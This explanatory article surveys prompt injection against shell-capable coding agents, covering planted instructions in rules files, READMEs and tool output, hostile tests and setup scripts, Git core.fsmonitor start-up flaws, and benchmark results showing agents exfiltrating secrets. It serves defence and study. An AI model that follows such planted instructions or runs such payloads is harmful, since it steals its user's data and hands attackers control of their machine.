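# Prompt injection against AI agents with shell access through repositories, web pages and tool output

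## Why can text that an agent reads turn into a shell command?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text containing instructions, the model reads it alongside the legitimate instructions from developers and users, and the model follows the attacker's instructions. The harm depends on what the software lets the model do. A chatbot that can only answer will give a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent can carry out the injected instruction, because it is a language model running in a loop where it chooses actions and reads their results. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor often act by running commands in a shell, a text interface such as bash that people and programs use to start other programs.

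The weakness became known in 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* records that the security company privately warned OpenAI on 3 May. In September, Riley Goodside posted some examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 printed it. A day after the post, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside's example is direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application and overrides its developer's instructions.

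Indirect injection dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an attacker who never interacts with the application directly. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository, and the application later fetches them while working for someone else. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion engines, and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. The comparison is almost literal for an agent with a shell, because the planted instructions can lead it to run commands.

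### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), follows the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, from a request to an answer. In its example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a project. Before the request reaches the model, the harness (the program around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions) gathers definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of what the shell tool may access, standing instructions from several sources, and the name of the current folder. OpenAI's server adds a system message at the front, and the user's request comes last. All this text is the context, which the model uses to choose its next action.

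The model responds with a tool call, a short structured text that names the shell tool and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The command has not run yet. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* teaches students that the model chooses the step, the harness checks policy and passes the call on, and the operating system runs the process with ordinary permissions. The harness then adds whatever the command printed to the context as tool output and sends everything back to the model. The model writes another tool call or, when it has finished, a message to the user. One request can set off many rounds. In the course slides, a single instruction to fix a bug and run the checks leads to six shell commands.

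The model retains nothing between rounds, so the harness has to resend the conversation each time, as Willison explains in *How coding agents work*. Codex deliberately leaves the earlier text unchanged, because an identical beginning reduces the computation needed for the next round. Unless the harness has since condensed the conversation, a sentence from a README read in round one is still in the context in round thirty, when the model is deciding about something quite different.

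### Role labels are part of the text

Codex sends OpenAI's servers a list of separate objects, each with its own type, role and content. The server then turns them into one sequence of tokens, which are whole numbers that stand for words and parts of words. OpenAI (2025) has published the format that its gpt-oss models use, in which token 200006 opens a message and token 200007 closes it. The role and content go between them, and in a tool result the tool's name replaces the role. The model writes a tool call by predicting one token at a time from all the tokens before it, and the user's request and a stranger's README enter that calculation in the same way.

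If the harness prevents anyone from inserting a genuine marker into a file, the labels correctly identify where each piece of text came from. How the model uses that information still depends on its training.

Developers train models to prioritize instructions by source. OpenAI's models learn to put system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool output. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one training method. OpenAI built conversations in which a lower-ranking message tries to make the model break a simple rule from a higher-ranking one, such as answering only yes or no. The model was rewarded when a script confirmed that it had followed the rule. On an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, the score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, rose from 0.84 to 0.95. On conflicts between system and developer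 messages, it stayed at 0.86.

Models vary widely in how well they resist instructions planted in tool output. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations, weighting every type of rule equally in the averages. The models kept to the higher-ranking instruction 84.6% of the time when a user contradicted the system prompt, but 69.6% of the time when the contradiction was in tool output. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool output. The tool-output scores ranged from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The perfect score is good evidence that training can make models much more resistant, though these injections came from fixed templates. An adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the target responds, is a harder test. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that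 models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, even against its label, which seems to be part of the problem.

Whether training could ever close the gap completely is another matter, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that it cannot. Their argument starts from a guessing problem. Take one internal representation from the model and guess whether it belongs to trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the best possible guesser errs with probability

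P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. Only a TV of exactly 1 gives a guesser that never errs. Where words first enter the model this condition fails at once, since "you" or "should" gets the same vector in a system prompt as in a README. Deeper in the network, the surrounding text, role markers included, has already altered those vectors. There Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap and do not derive it, which weakens the result just where a trained model would do its separating.

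The rest of the proof is easier to accept. Untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and a finite amount of training cannot certify the right behaviour for endlessly many encodings of the same message. If the whole proof holds, a model of this kind cannot guarantee on its own that injected text will never influence its actions. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, which has to be measured. It also does not apply to designs that make the decision outside the model, for instance in a separate policy program that authorises tool calls.

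### The comparison with SQL injection

Web developers know how to fix a similar problem in SQL, a language for querying databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting a username from a web form into a string of SQL. An attacker can then enter a username that contains a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table, and the database cannot distinguish the attacker's text from the programmer's. In 2022, Willison compared prompt injection to this problem and described the standard fix, the parameterised query. The program writes the query with a placeholder and sends the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains.

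Willison wanted the same for language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. An OpenAI model of the time already accepted the two separately, but injections in the data still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Delimiters, role labels and written warnings are still worth having, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they are not a hard security boundary, and nothing in the way a model processes its context would justify treating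 them as one.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on limiting what a fooled model can do.

### What a shell adds

Many applications give a model a fixed set of tools, such as one for looking up the weather or searching a calendar. An attacker who controls the model can do only what those tools allow. To estimate the damage, David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly. An attacker with a weather tool could do little harm, but one with bash would control roughly the user's whole account. A shell can run any program on the machine and download others. It can read every file the user can read, which on a developer's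 laptop may well include passwords for cloud services and keys to other servers, and it can contact any network address the machine can reach. A single command line can do all of this. The attacker doesn't need to defeat the operating system's protections, because the process runs as the user.

David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. A coding agent breaks this rule in ordinary work when it opens a stranger's repository with its user's full privileges.

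### What the attacker controls

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), the weakest attacker can post an issue, a pull request or a code comment in a repository, and publish web pages. A stronger attacker can also publish extensions, or servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Neither can change the agent's system prompt, intercept communication between the user and the agent, or reach the user's machine except through the agent. The paper assumes that the user is honest and asks for something reasonable.

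The attacker has only text to work with, and it reaches the agent mainly through repositories, web pages and tool output. The goal is often exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read, though Maloyan and Namiot also list backdoors in code, higher privileges, disruption and lasting access. The attacker usually doesn't know what the user will ask or which files the machine holds, but a capable model makes up for some of this. Greshake and colleagues suspected in 2023 that an attacker might only have to state a goal and could leave the steps to the model.

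### From a planted sentence to a command

In an invented example, Ana downloads a small open-source date library and asks her agent why one of its tests fails. Somebody has added a line to the library's testing notes, asking any assistant that works on the project to first create an empty file called hello.txt in the home folder.

1. The agent looks for documentation and prints the testing notes, and the planted line enters the context as tool output. An injection probe, a detector that checks incoming tool output for injected instructions before the agent acts on it, could have flagged the line here.
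2. The model chooses its next action. It could have treated the line as mere content of a document and gone on to the failing test. Instead it takes the line for a setup step and writes a tool call that creates the file.
3. The harness receives the call. A confirmation step, a pause in which a person must approve an action before it runs, would have given Ana the chance to refuse. An action classifier, a model that judges each proposed action and blocks those it finds dangerous, might have stepped in as well, though hardly over an empty file. Ana has switched on auto-run, the setting in which commands run without anyone's approval.
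4. Bash creates the file with Ana's permissions. A sandbox, meaning limits that the operating system or a container sets on the files, network and processes a command can reach, would have made the command fail if it had confined writing to the project folder.
5. The empty result joins the context and the agent returns to the test. Ana gets a correct answer to her question and may never notice the file.

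In a real attack, the command would read private data and send it over the network, so blocking unknown network addresses would provide another chance to stop it. The model's mistake in step 2 is understandable because testing notes contain many genuine setup steps, and an agent that ignored them all would be of little use. The model has to work out which instructions in a document belong to the task, even though the document's author may have written malicious ones to look like part of it.

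### Three routes to a hostile command

People use "prompt injection" loosely for almost any attack that reaches an agent through a repository. Ana's case is prompt injection in the strict sense because the model obeyed injected text. Better training can help prevent this, as can every other safeguard between the text and the shell command.

Suppose instead that the notes are clean and the library's test file contains the line of code that creates hello.txt. Ana asks the agent to run the tests, and running them creates the file. A human developer who ran the same tests would also have run the hostile code. Ranking instructions doesn't help here, because the agent ran the tests on Ana's own instruction. A sandbox does help if it covers the process that runs the code. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex applies only to the agent's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers must enforce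 their own limits.

Text in a project folder can also become a shell command without passing through the model. Some harnesses read settings from the folder, and a setting can name a command for the harness to run at startup. If an attacker wrote that setting, the harness runs the command without any input from the model, so even a model that never fell for an injection could not refuse it. The fix should be made in the harness, which can ignore such settings until the user has decided to trust the folder.

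Real attacks can combine these routes. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot through which injected text could lead the harness to apply altered settings. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025.

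## How does a repository turn an agent against its user?

A repository is a project's folder together with the history of its changes. Most public ones are on hosting sites such as GitHub, where anybody can clone them (copy them to their own computer). A clone contains every file the project tracks, including many the user will never open, such as documentation, tests, build scripts and, increasingly, files written for coding agents. Some people run the agent in a container for safety, but they mount the project folder, which makes everything in it available inside the container, including any hostile files.

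How the agent encounters a file depends on the file's purpose. The harness loads rules files and skills, which contain guidance for agents, before the model chooses its first action. The model reads READMEs and code comments as it works because they look useful. It runs tests and build scripts as part of the task, often without reading them first.

### Who can write to a repository

Anyone can create a repository in a few minutes and put anything in it. An attacker can publish a hostile project and promote it on developer forums. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes ways into other people's projects. One is to submit a pull request, a proposed change that needs the maintainers' approval, and hope that the reviewers skim the documentation. Another is to alter the documentation of a widely used library, which agents may reach by following links from elsewhere.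 *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds taking over a contributor's account. It also mentions campaigns that use fake stars, GitHub's marks of approval, to make a malicious project look popular.

Outsiders can easily add text to a repository's tests, since maintainers usually want a pull request that fixes a bug to include a test. Sometimes the attacker is the maintainer. The AI Now Institute recounts that in May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

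Almost anyone with an account can post an issue, such as a bug report or a request, on a public project's page. Issues are not part of a clone. An issue reaches the agent when the user pastes it into a request, the agent looks it up, or an automated pipeline starts an agent to work on it. A project sent as a zip file or a shared folder can also contain Git settings that name a command to run, as Heaton (2026) warns in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*.

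### Rules files and skills

A rules file is a repository file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the harness loads as guidance for the agent. It might list naming conventions or the commands for building the project. A skill is a folder with instructions for one kind of job in a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with other files beside it. Zhu and colleagues write the first prompt that the model receives as

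I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

where ⊕ joins texts end to end, P_sys is the system prompt, P_sr the skills and rules, and P_user the user's request. Whoever controls the rules file therefore has text in the context from the start of every task in that folder. It arrives among the developer's own guidance, whereas a README arrives later as tool output, the source that OpenAI trains its models to rank lowest.

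Developers also import this guidance from strangers. For their experiments, Zhu and colleagues collected 480 rules files from 85 public repositories and 480 skills from only three repositories, one of which held 373. Their search favoured popular projects, which exaggerates the concentration, but an attacker who took over one such collection could still reach many agents.

The first large test of this way of getting injected text to an agent is now dated, since it used the models of May 2025. For *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test system called AIShellJack. They took five rules files from a popular public collection, matched each to a real project and inserted one malicious instruction at a time. Their 314 payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once inside a system. Most payloads only described an action in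 neutral technical language and left the model to work out the command, much as Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023. A script then opened Cursor or GitHub Copilot with auto-run on and prompted it to refactor the project (reorganise its code) according to the rules.

Cursor, choosing its own model, ran a matching command for between 66.9% and 84.1% of the payloads, depending on the project. On one of the five projects Liu and colleagues also compared products and models:

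| Product | Model | Share of 314 payloads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same Claude model was much easier to misuse in Cursor than in Copilot, and so was Gemini, which suggests that the harness contributed to the difference.

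The study counted a run as successful if the agent executed a command that partly matched the expected one, whether or not it achieved anything. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action, which would lower the top success rate to about 75%. Exfiltration was the least successful category, at 55.6%, though it contained only nine payloads. Attacks that only explored the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time.

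The result also depended heavily on how the payload presented the action. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded across different user requests, even when the user never mentioned the rules file. Removing the wording that made the injected action seem compulsory reduced this to one or none. The high success rates therefore apply only to one template and the models it worked on. The average malicious file may be less effective, but an attacker can try several templates and keep the best.

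On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a planted rules file, AGENTS.md, in a customer's Downloads folder. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), the file contained an instruction to install a known malicious package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. Forever stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but could not determine how the file got there.

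*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) describes an attack that used an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The user didn't need to clone a project, because coding agents load instruction files from whatever folder they start in. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with an installation step near the end presented as preparation for the user's task. About half of the customers of Forever, a company that offers monitoring, start coding agents in Downloads. In Forever's own tests with similar files, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Because Forever chose the attack and has a product to promote, that figure is a poor guide to how often agents follow such files in general. The tests do show that a current product could still treat a stranger's file as guidance.

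There may be many more such files. *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (Workloft, 2026) says that the security company JFrog reported 42 repositories seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. Workloft, which runs a scheduled agent with real credentials, responded by fingerprinting every instruction file it trusts and scanning any file that is new or has changed. The scan caught all ten malicious test files that Workloft had written and wrongly flagged three of 116 real files. Catching its own examples is little evidence that the scan would stop a determined attacker, but tracking changes takes little effort and at least gives someone a reason to check the changed files.

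### READMEs and other text the agent looks up

A README reaches the context only if the agent opens it, which is likely because projects usually put their installation instructions there. The model then has to tell a planted setup step from the genuine ones, as Ana's agent did.

Kao and colleagues tested prompt injection with 500 READMEs from real GitHub projects in five programming languages. In the setup or requirements section, they inserted an instruction that would send a private file to an outside server. Two other annotators checked that the addition looked plausible. The main target was Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a terminal, file access and a network connection. An attack counted as successful only if the private data reached the server, which happened in 85% of runs in the configuration most favorable to the attacker. The programming language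 and the position of the instruction in the file made little difference. The agent also followed links from the README and carried out instructions in the linked documents.

In a smaller comparison with seven trials per method, copying the private file to a server succeeded six times, uploading it through an application also succeeded six times, and emailing it succeeded once. Seven trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the wide gap suggests that the model associated email, but not file copying, with leaking data.

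Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old, and the evidence on other models is also old, and weaker. In a simulation with no real files to steal, agents built on GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small OpenAI model called a data-leaking function in 46% to 79% of runs. Kao and colleagues also tried OpenDevin, an open-source agent. It found the file and wrote the right command to copy it, but its container blocked outbound traffic. They describe this as "a capability gap, not a security gap", which seems backwards, because the model was fooled and the sandbox kept the file from leaving, as it is meant to.

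Kao and colleagues asked fifteen participants at a European university to review three poisoned READMEs each and improve the clarity of the text, deliberately not mentioning security. None of the participants identified the injected instruction as suspicious. In 40% of the reviews, they complained about grammar or awkward phrasing and raised no security concern. The result is good evidence about how people read a README in ordinary work, but it does not establish that a reviewer looking for an attack would miss one.

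Automatic detectors had mixed results. Simple scanners that flagged nearly all the poisoned files also flagged at least 70% of the clean ones, because installation guides are full of commands and addresses. When asked only whether a README was safe, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 flagged 90% of the files with a directly inserted instruction and none of the clean ones, but missed most attacks in a harder variant. Kao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is reliable. That is fair if a detector is the only defence, but catching 90% of directly inserted instructions with a one-line question is a better result than their conclusion suggests.

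### From setup notes to a stranger's shell

The instruction that leads to harm need not look like an instruction to an AI at all. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, built a demonstration for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products. The user asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running, and the attack proceeds like this:

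1. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the project's requirements.
2. It tries to use the software, which stops with an error because nobody has initialised it. The error message names the command that will fix this.
3. Claude Code runs that command, as a developer probably would.
4. The command starts a setup script, which fetches a value from the internet and executes it.
5. The value, which the attacker controls, opens an interactive shell on the user's machine for the attacker.

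Meanwhile, the terminal shows two harmless lines about setting up the environment. The attacker can now do whatever the user can. The model was only trying to fix an error, and the command that opened a shell for the attacker was not in its context when it acted.

Hall and Engelbrecht state that the repository contains no malicious code. The final command is not in any of the files, so the attacker can replace it at any time without changing the project. But the setup script does contain a line that executes whatever it downloads, and a careful reviewer should object to such a line even if the current download is harmless. They recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. They describe a single demonstration and give no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would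 work.

### Tests and build scripts

The most detailed measurements of hostile code in repositories come from CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. To find out which user habits are risky, they kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied what an ordinary user does, whereas earlier work had mostly varied the attack.

They chose 20 real repositories, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. All had working tests and a record of solved issues. The user's request was to set up the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. Each request came in four styles of writing, and the agent had no extra guidance, a set of ordinary skills, or those skills plus security rules. Two versions of the attack, one more visible than the other, completed the design:

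4 tasks × 4 styles × 3 kinds of guidance × 20 repositories × 2 versions = 1,920 runs

Zhu and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.4 in an isolated container, with permission to do everything without confirmation. They put the hostile code in a build or configuration file for the setup task and in a test file for the other tasks. When the code ran, it read a planted secret and sent it to a mock server standing in for the attacker's. An attack counted as successful if the secret arrived. GPT-4o then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had explicitly recognised the malicious content. On a sample of 192 runs, GPT-4o and human annotators found the same overall rate of recognition, with a few disagreements in each direction.

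| Task | Hostile code in | Runs in which the secret was stolen | Runs in which the agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Setting up the project | build or configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Adding a feature | test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fixing a bug | test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Each row is based on about 480 runs, enough to rule out chance as the cause of the large differences. The secret was more than five times as likely to leak when the user asked the agent to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug.

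When Codex fixed bugs, it usually kept the secret because it read and edited selected parts of the code and was less likely to execute the poisoned test. Greater caution does not explain this, since it raised almost no alerts on those tasks. Short, incomplete requests also reduced theft, from 25.8% of runs to 20.5%. One pair of runs on a keyboard firmware project suggests that these requests protected the secret by making the agent do less work, which users are unlikely to want. The agent issued six test commands and reached the hostile code when given the full request, but issued only two and did not reach it when given the short one.

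Setting up a project and running its tests both involve executing its code, so the contrast between them needs another explanation. Zhu and colleagues used the runs without extra guidance to check whether the agent had overlooked the test files. It opened the poisoned file in 86.4% of setup runs and 72.3% of test runs, so it usually had the chance to notice. When it opened the file, it raised an alert in 35.7% of setup runs but only 11.3% of test runs.

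Their explanation is that the task shapes how the agent reads a file. In the repository of axios, a popular JavaScript library, the agent setting up the project read the configuration file as something to audit. It noticed a suspicious command that would run before installation and warned the user. The agent running the tests treated a poisoned test file as something it needed for its task. It kept fixing failures and rerunning the tests, and the secret was stolen.

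This is plausible, since hostile installation commands are a well-known trick and a test file is meant to be run. But setup runs had the hostile code in a configuration file and test runs had it in a test file, so either the task or the type of file could explain the difference. Putting the same code in the same file for both requests would isolate the effect of the task.

The security rules included bans on running unverified code and requirements to confirm before making network requests. Adding them to ordinary skills raised the share of runs with alerts from 10.1% to 14.8%. Theft fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the rate with no guidance was 22.6%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the alert often comes too late. An agent that runs the tests, reads the output and then reports something odd has followed the instruction to be vigilant, but the secret was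 stolen when the tests ran. They recommend that the harness block execution when the agent raises an alert, which would help only if the agent raised it before the theft.

Adding security rules may have a modest benefit that the averages hide. On setup tasks, where the agent was already inclined to audit, the detailed results work out to theft in 26% of runs with ordinary skills and 19% with security rules added. On test tasks, theft fell from 49% to 43%. Each percentage is based on 160 runs, too few to be confident in either difference.

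Other products leaked the secret less often, though the reasons are unclear. Without extra guidance, Codex leaked it in 22.6% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 23.0% with the newer GPT-5.5. OpenCode, an open-source agent, leaked it in only 7.7% of runs with GPT-5.4, but it also completed fewer tasks than Codex. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 leaked it in 6.6% of 610 runs, and Zhu and colleagues recorded no completed tasks in those runs. An agent that gives up early will rarely reach the hostile code, so these figures don't show which products are safer.

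Asking an agent for a security review of an unfamiliar project before using it is risky if the agent can execute the project's code, even if agents are more alert when they audit. In its Friendly Fire demonstration, the AI Now Institute asked Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to review a modified copy of an open-source library for security problems. The attacker's code ran on the machine that hosted the agent.

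### How much of this is prompt injection?

Zhu and colleagues describe CIPR as a prompt-injection benchmark, but it mostly tests whether an agent notices malware before running it. The payload is ordinary program code with no message for the model, and like the hostile test file in Ana's date library, it would also have worked against a person who ran the tests. Most of what they measured is therefore not prompt injection in the strict sense.

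Their figures even allow a rough count of the thefts in which the model had nothing to notice. In the test runs without extra guidance, the agent opened the poisoned file 72.3% of the time, and 51.3% of those runs ended in theft:

0.723 × 0.513 ≈ 0.371

In 37.1% of all these runs, the theft happened after the agent had opened the file. The total theft rate was 44.7%, so the other 7.6 percentage points, or about one theft in six, came from runs in which the agent never opened the file. For setup, the share was nearly one in four. Training the agent to resist instructions could not have prevented these thefts, because the hostile text never entered its context.

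There are still good reasons to study these attacks together with prompt injection. An agent can read a test file in seconds, and a user who delegates the work may reasonably expect it to object to code that sends private files to an unknown server. If it reads such code and runs it anyway, it has made an error of judgement that a better model might avoid. It is unknown whether agents are worse than people at this. CIPR has no human comparison, and many developers install packages and run tests without reading them first.

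The distinction matters most for choosing a defence. AIShellJack and the README study depend on the model treating a stranger's text as guidance, so better training addresses them directly. The 0DIN demonstration combines features of those attacks and CIPR's hostile tests, because an error message steered the model towards a script, and the script did the damage. Blocking unknown network addresses would have prevented every theft in CIPR, since a theft counted only if the secret reached a server. Such blocking is easy for a test suite that runs offline but harder during project setup, when the agent usually has to download other people's code.

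## Can a repository run code before the model reads anything?

A repository can run code before the model reads anything whenever the harness starts a program named in the project's settings. Most of the flaws of this kind that security companies published in summer and autumn 2026 are ordinary software bugs. The best known repeats a mistake that Microsoft fixed in its code editor in 2021.

### What happens at start-up

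Products differ in the details and the order, but a session typically begins like this:

1. The user starts the agent in a project folder.
2. The harness runs Git, the program that records a project's history, to find out the current branch and which files have changed. This information goes into the context. Git reads its own settings from the folder, and some of them can name a program.
3. The harness shows the workspace trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder.
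4. If the user accepts, the harness loads the project's settings and hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. It also starts any MCP servers the project lists. A server on the user's own machine is a program, so its configuration has to name one.
5. The user types a request, and the model reads text from the repository for the first time.

Repository content can therefore specify a program that runs at step 2 or step 4. Step 2 only requires the user to open the folder, while step 4 happens after the user has accepted the trust prompt.

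### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, the company Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. Seven of the eight involve a Git setting called core.fsmonitor, according to Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026). The setting specifies a helper program that identifies changed files, which saves time in large projects. Git starts the helper whenever it refreshes its list of files, as it does for the harness's query at step 2. An attacker who writes the setting can therefore choose the program that Git runs.

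OpenAI's own description of the flaw in Codex, reproduced in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*, confirms that the helper ran outside the command sandbox and without an approval prompt. It could read, change or delete the user's files. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) gives the state of the flaws when Manifold published them:

| Agent | When the command ran | State on 1 September 2026 |
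|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, start-up | before the user accepted the trust prompt | fix in place by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | before the user accepted the trust prompt | no fix |
| Codex | while the harness collected Git data | fix in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool |
| Cursor | when the user opened the folder | fix available |
| goose | when the user ran its review command | fix in version 1.44.0 |
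| Hermes Agent | before the user accepted the trust prompt | no fix |
| Qwen Code | before the user had signed in | no fix |
| Grok Build | at the user's first keystroke | no fix |

Some vendors took the reports more seriously than others. The developer paddo describes each response in the blog post *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026). OpenAI published three advisories, and Alibaba's security team accepted the report on Qwen Code. Manifold tried six times to get an assessment from the makers of Hermes Agent and received none. xAI closed the Grok Build report as a duplicate of an earlier one, which it had classed as only "informative".

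### Why a zip file carries the setting and a clone does not

Git keeps a project's local settings and history in a hidden folder named .git. Cloning, fetching and pulling transfer the history but not the settings file, so the attacker's setting doesn't reach the user's machine that way. A zip file, shared drive, synced folder or USB stick carries the whole .git folder, including the settings. If a colleague had sent Ana the date library as a zip file, starting her agent in the unpacked folder could have been enough to run the colleague's program.

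This narrows the attack considerably, since most developers get open-source code by cloning it. But Digital Matters points out that web agencies often receive a client's old site as a folder, because the client never had a repository address to give them.

Cloning gives only partial protection. Justin Steven's 2022 advisory, *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, describes how an attacker can hide a second Git repository, including its settings, among the first one's ordinary files, which cloning copies. Git later added an option to refuse these embedded repositories. The security vendor grith tested that option against a setting delivered in the main .git folder and found that the setting's command still ran. Blanking the setting on every Git call stopped the command.

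Cloning a repository also copies the agent's settings files, because they are ordinary project files. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, published by the code-analysis company Sonar in April 2026, Nizry found that two kinds of Claude Code setting ran commands before the trust prompt appeared. These were hooks and a setting that names a script for supplying the user's access key. Anthropic had patched both by mid-December 2025, but in the affected versions, starting Claude Code in a cloned hostile project could run the attacker's commands.

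### Why the bug kept coming back

Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code, had the core.fsmonitor problem in 2021. Microsoft fixed it by not running Git at all until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic's fixes to Claude Code took longer to settle:

- In November 2025, version 2.0.34 stopped running Git's status query before the trust prompt.
- Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands at that stage, and that a different setting could make one of them start a program. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71.
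- Manifold found the original start-up behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. Version 2.1.196 closed it.
- On 15 July, Manifold reported the flaw in the cloud review command, which involves a Git setting it has not named. The flaw was still there in version 2.1.252 on 1 September, and Digital Matters described it as unresolved later that month.

paddo has a convincing explanation. Rather than hold Git back until the user has answered, Claude Code removes dangerous settings at each place where it calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git has to do the same, and the cloud review command, which Anthropic added after Nizry's findings, did not. OpenAI's three advisories, each about a different Git setting, suggest the same weakness in fixing settings one at a time. paddo also tested Claude Code 2.1.259 with a harmless script and found the start-up path closed, at least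 when Claude Code ran a single request and exited.

These bugs are not hard to find. Vendors told Manifold that five of its eight reports duplicated earlier ones. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes another bug, found by a contestant at the hacking competition Pwn2Own, in which opening a malicious folder in Codex ran code. The organisers reported it to OpenAI on 2 June.

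### What the trust prompt allows

Even if a harness waits for the user's answer, its developers still have to decide what a yes permits. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) examined what a repository can run between that answer and the first request to the model. Hooks are the obvious route, and OpenAI had already added a second check for them in Codex, which computes a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it. If the definition changes, the user has to review it again. The fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook calls, so an attacker could change the script without triggering another review.

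Datadog demonstrated two ways to run code without a hook. In Codex 0.143.0, a project could list an attacker's program as an MCP server, and Codex started it without the second review and before the model had used any tool. In Claude Code 2.1.185, the project's settings could change where the computer looked for programs, so when the harness called Git for its own purposes, it ran a program from the repository instead. Neither method needed a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

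The same survey lists other places to hide a command, including skills, editor tasks, settings for development containers and files that Python or Node.js load when they start. Datadog demonstrated only two routes in this article, and it sells a product for detecting such attacks. But however many of the others work, Datadog is right that a reviewer has to check them all, because an attacker needs only one. Datadog offers a search command that finds many of the relevant settings but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project safe.

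Criminals already use start-up commands. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Datadog mentions three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever the developer reopened the project. Tenable describes malware that searches an infected machine for coding agents and adds a hook to each one, so the malware runs again at every session.

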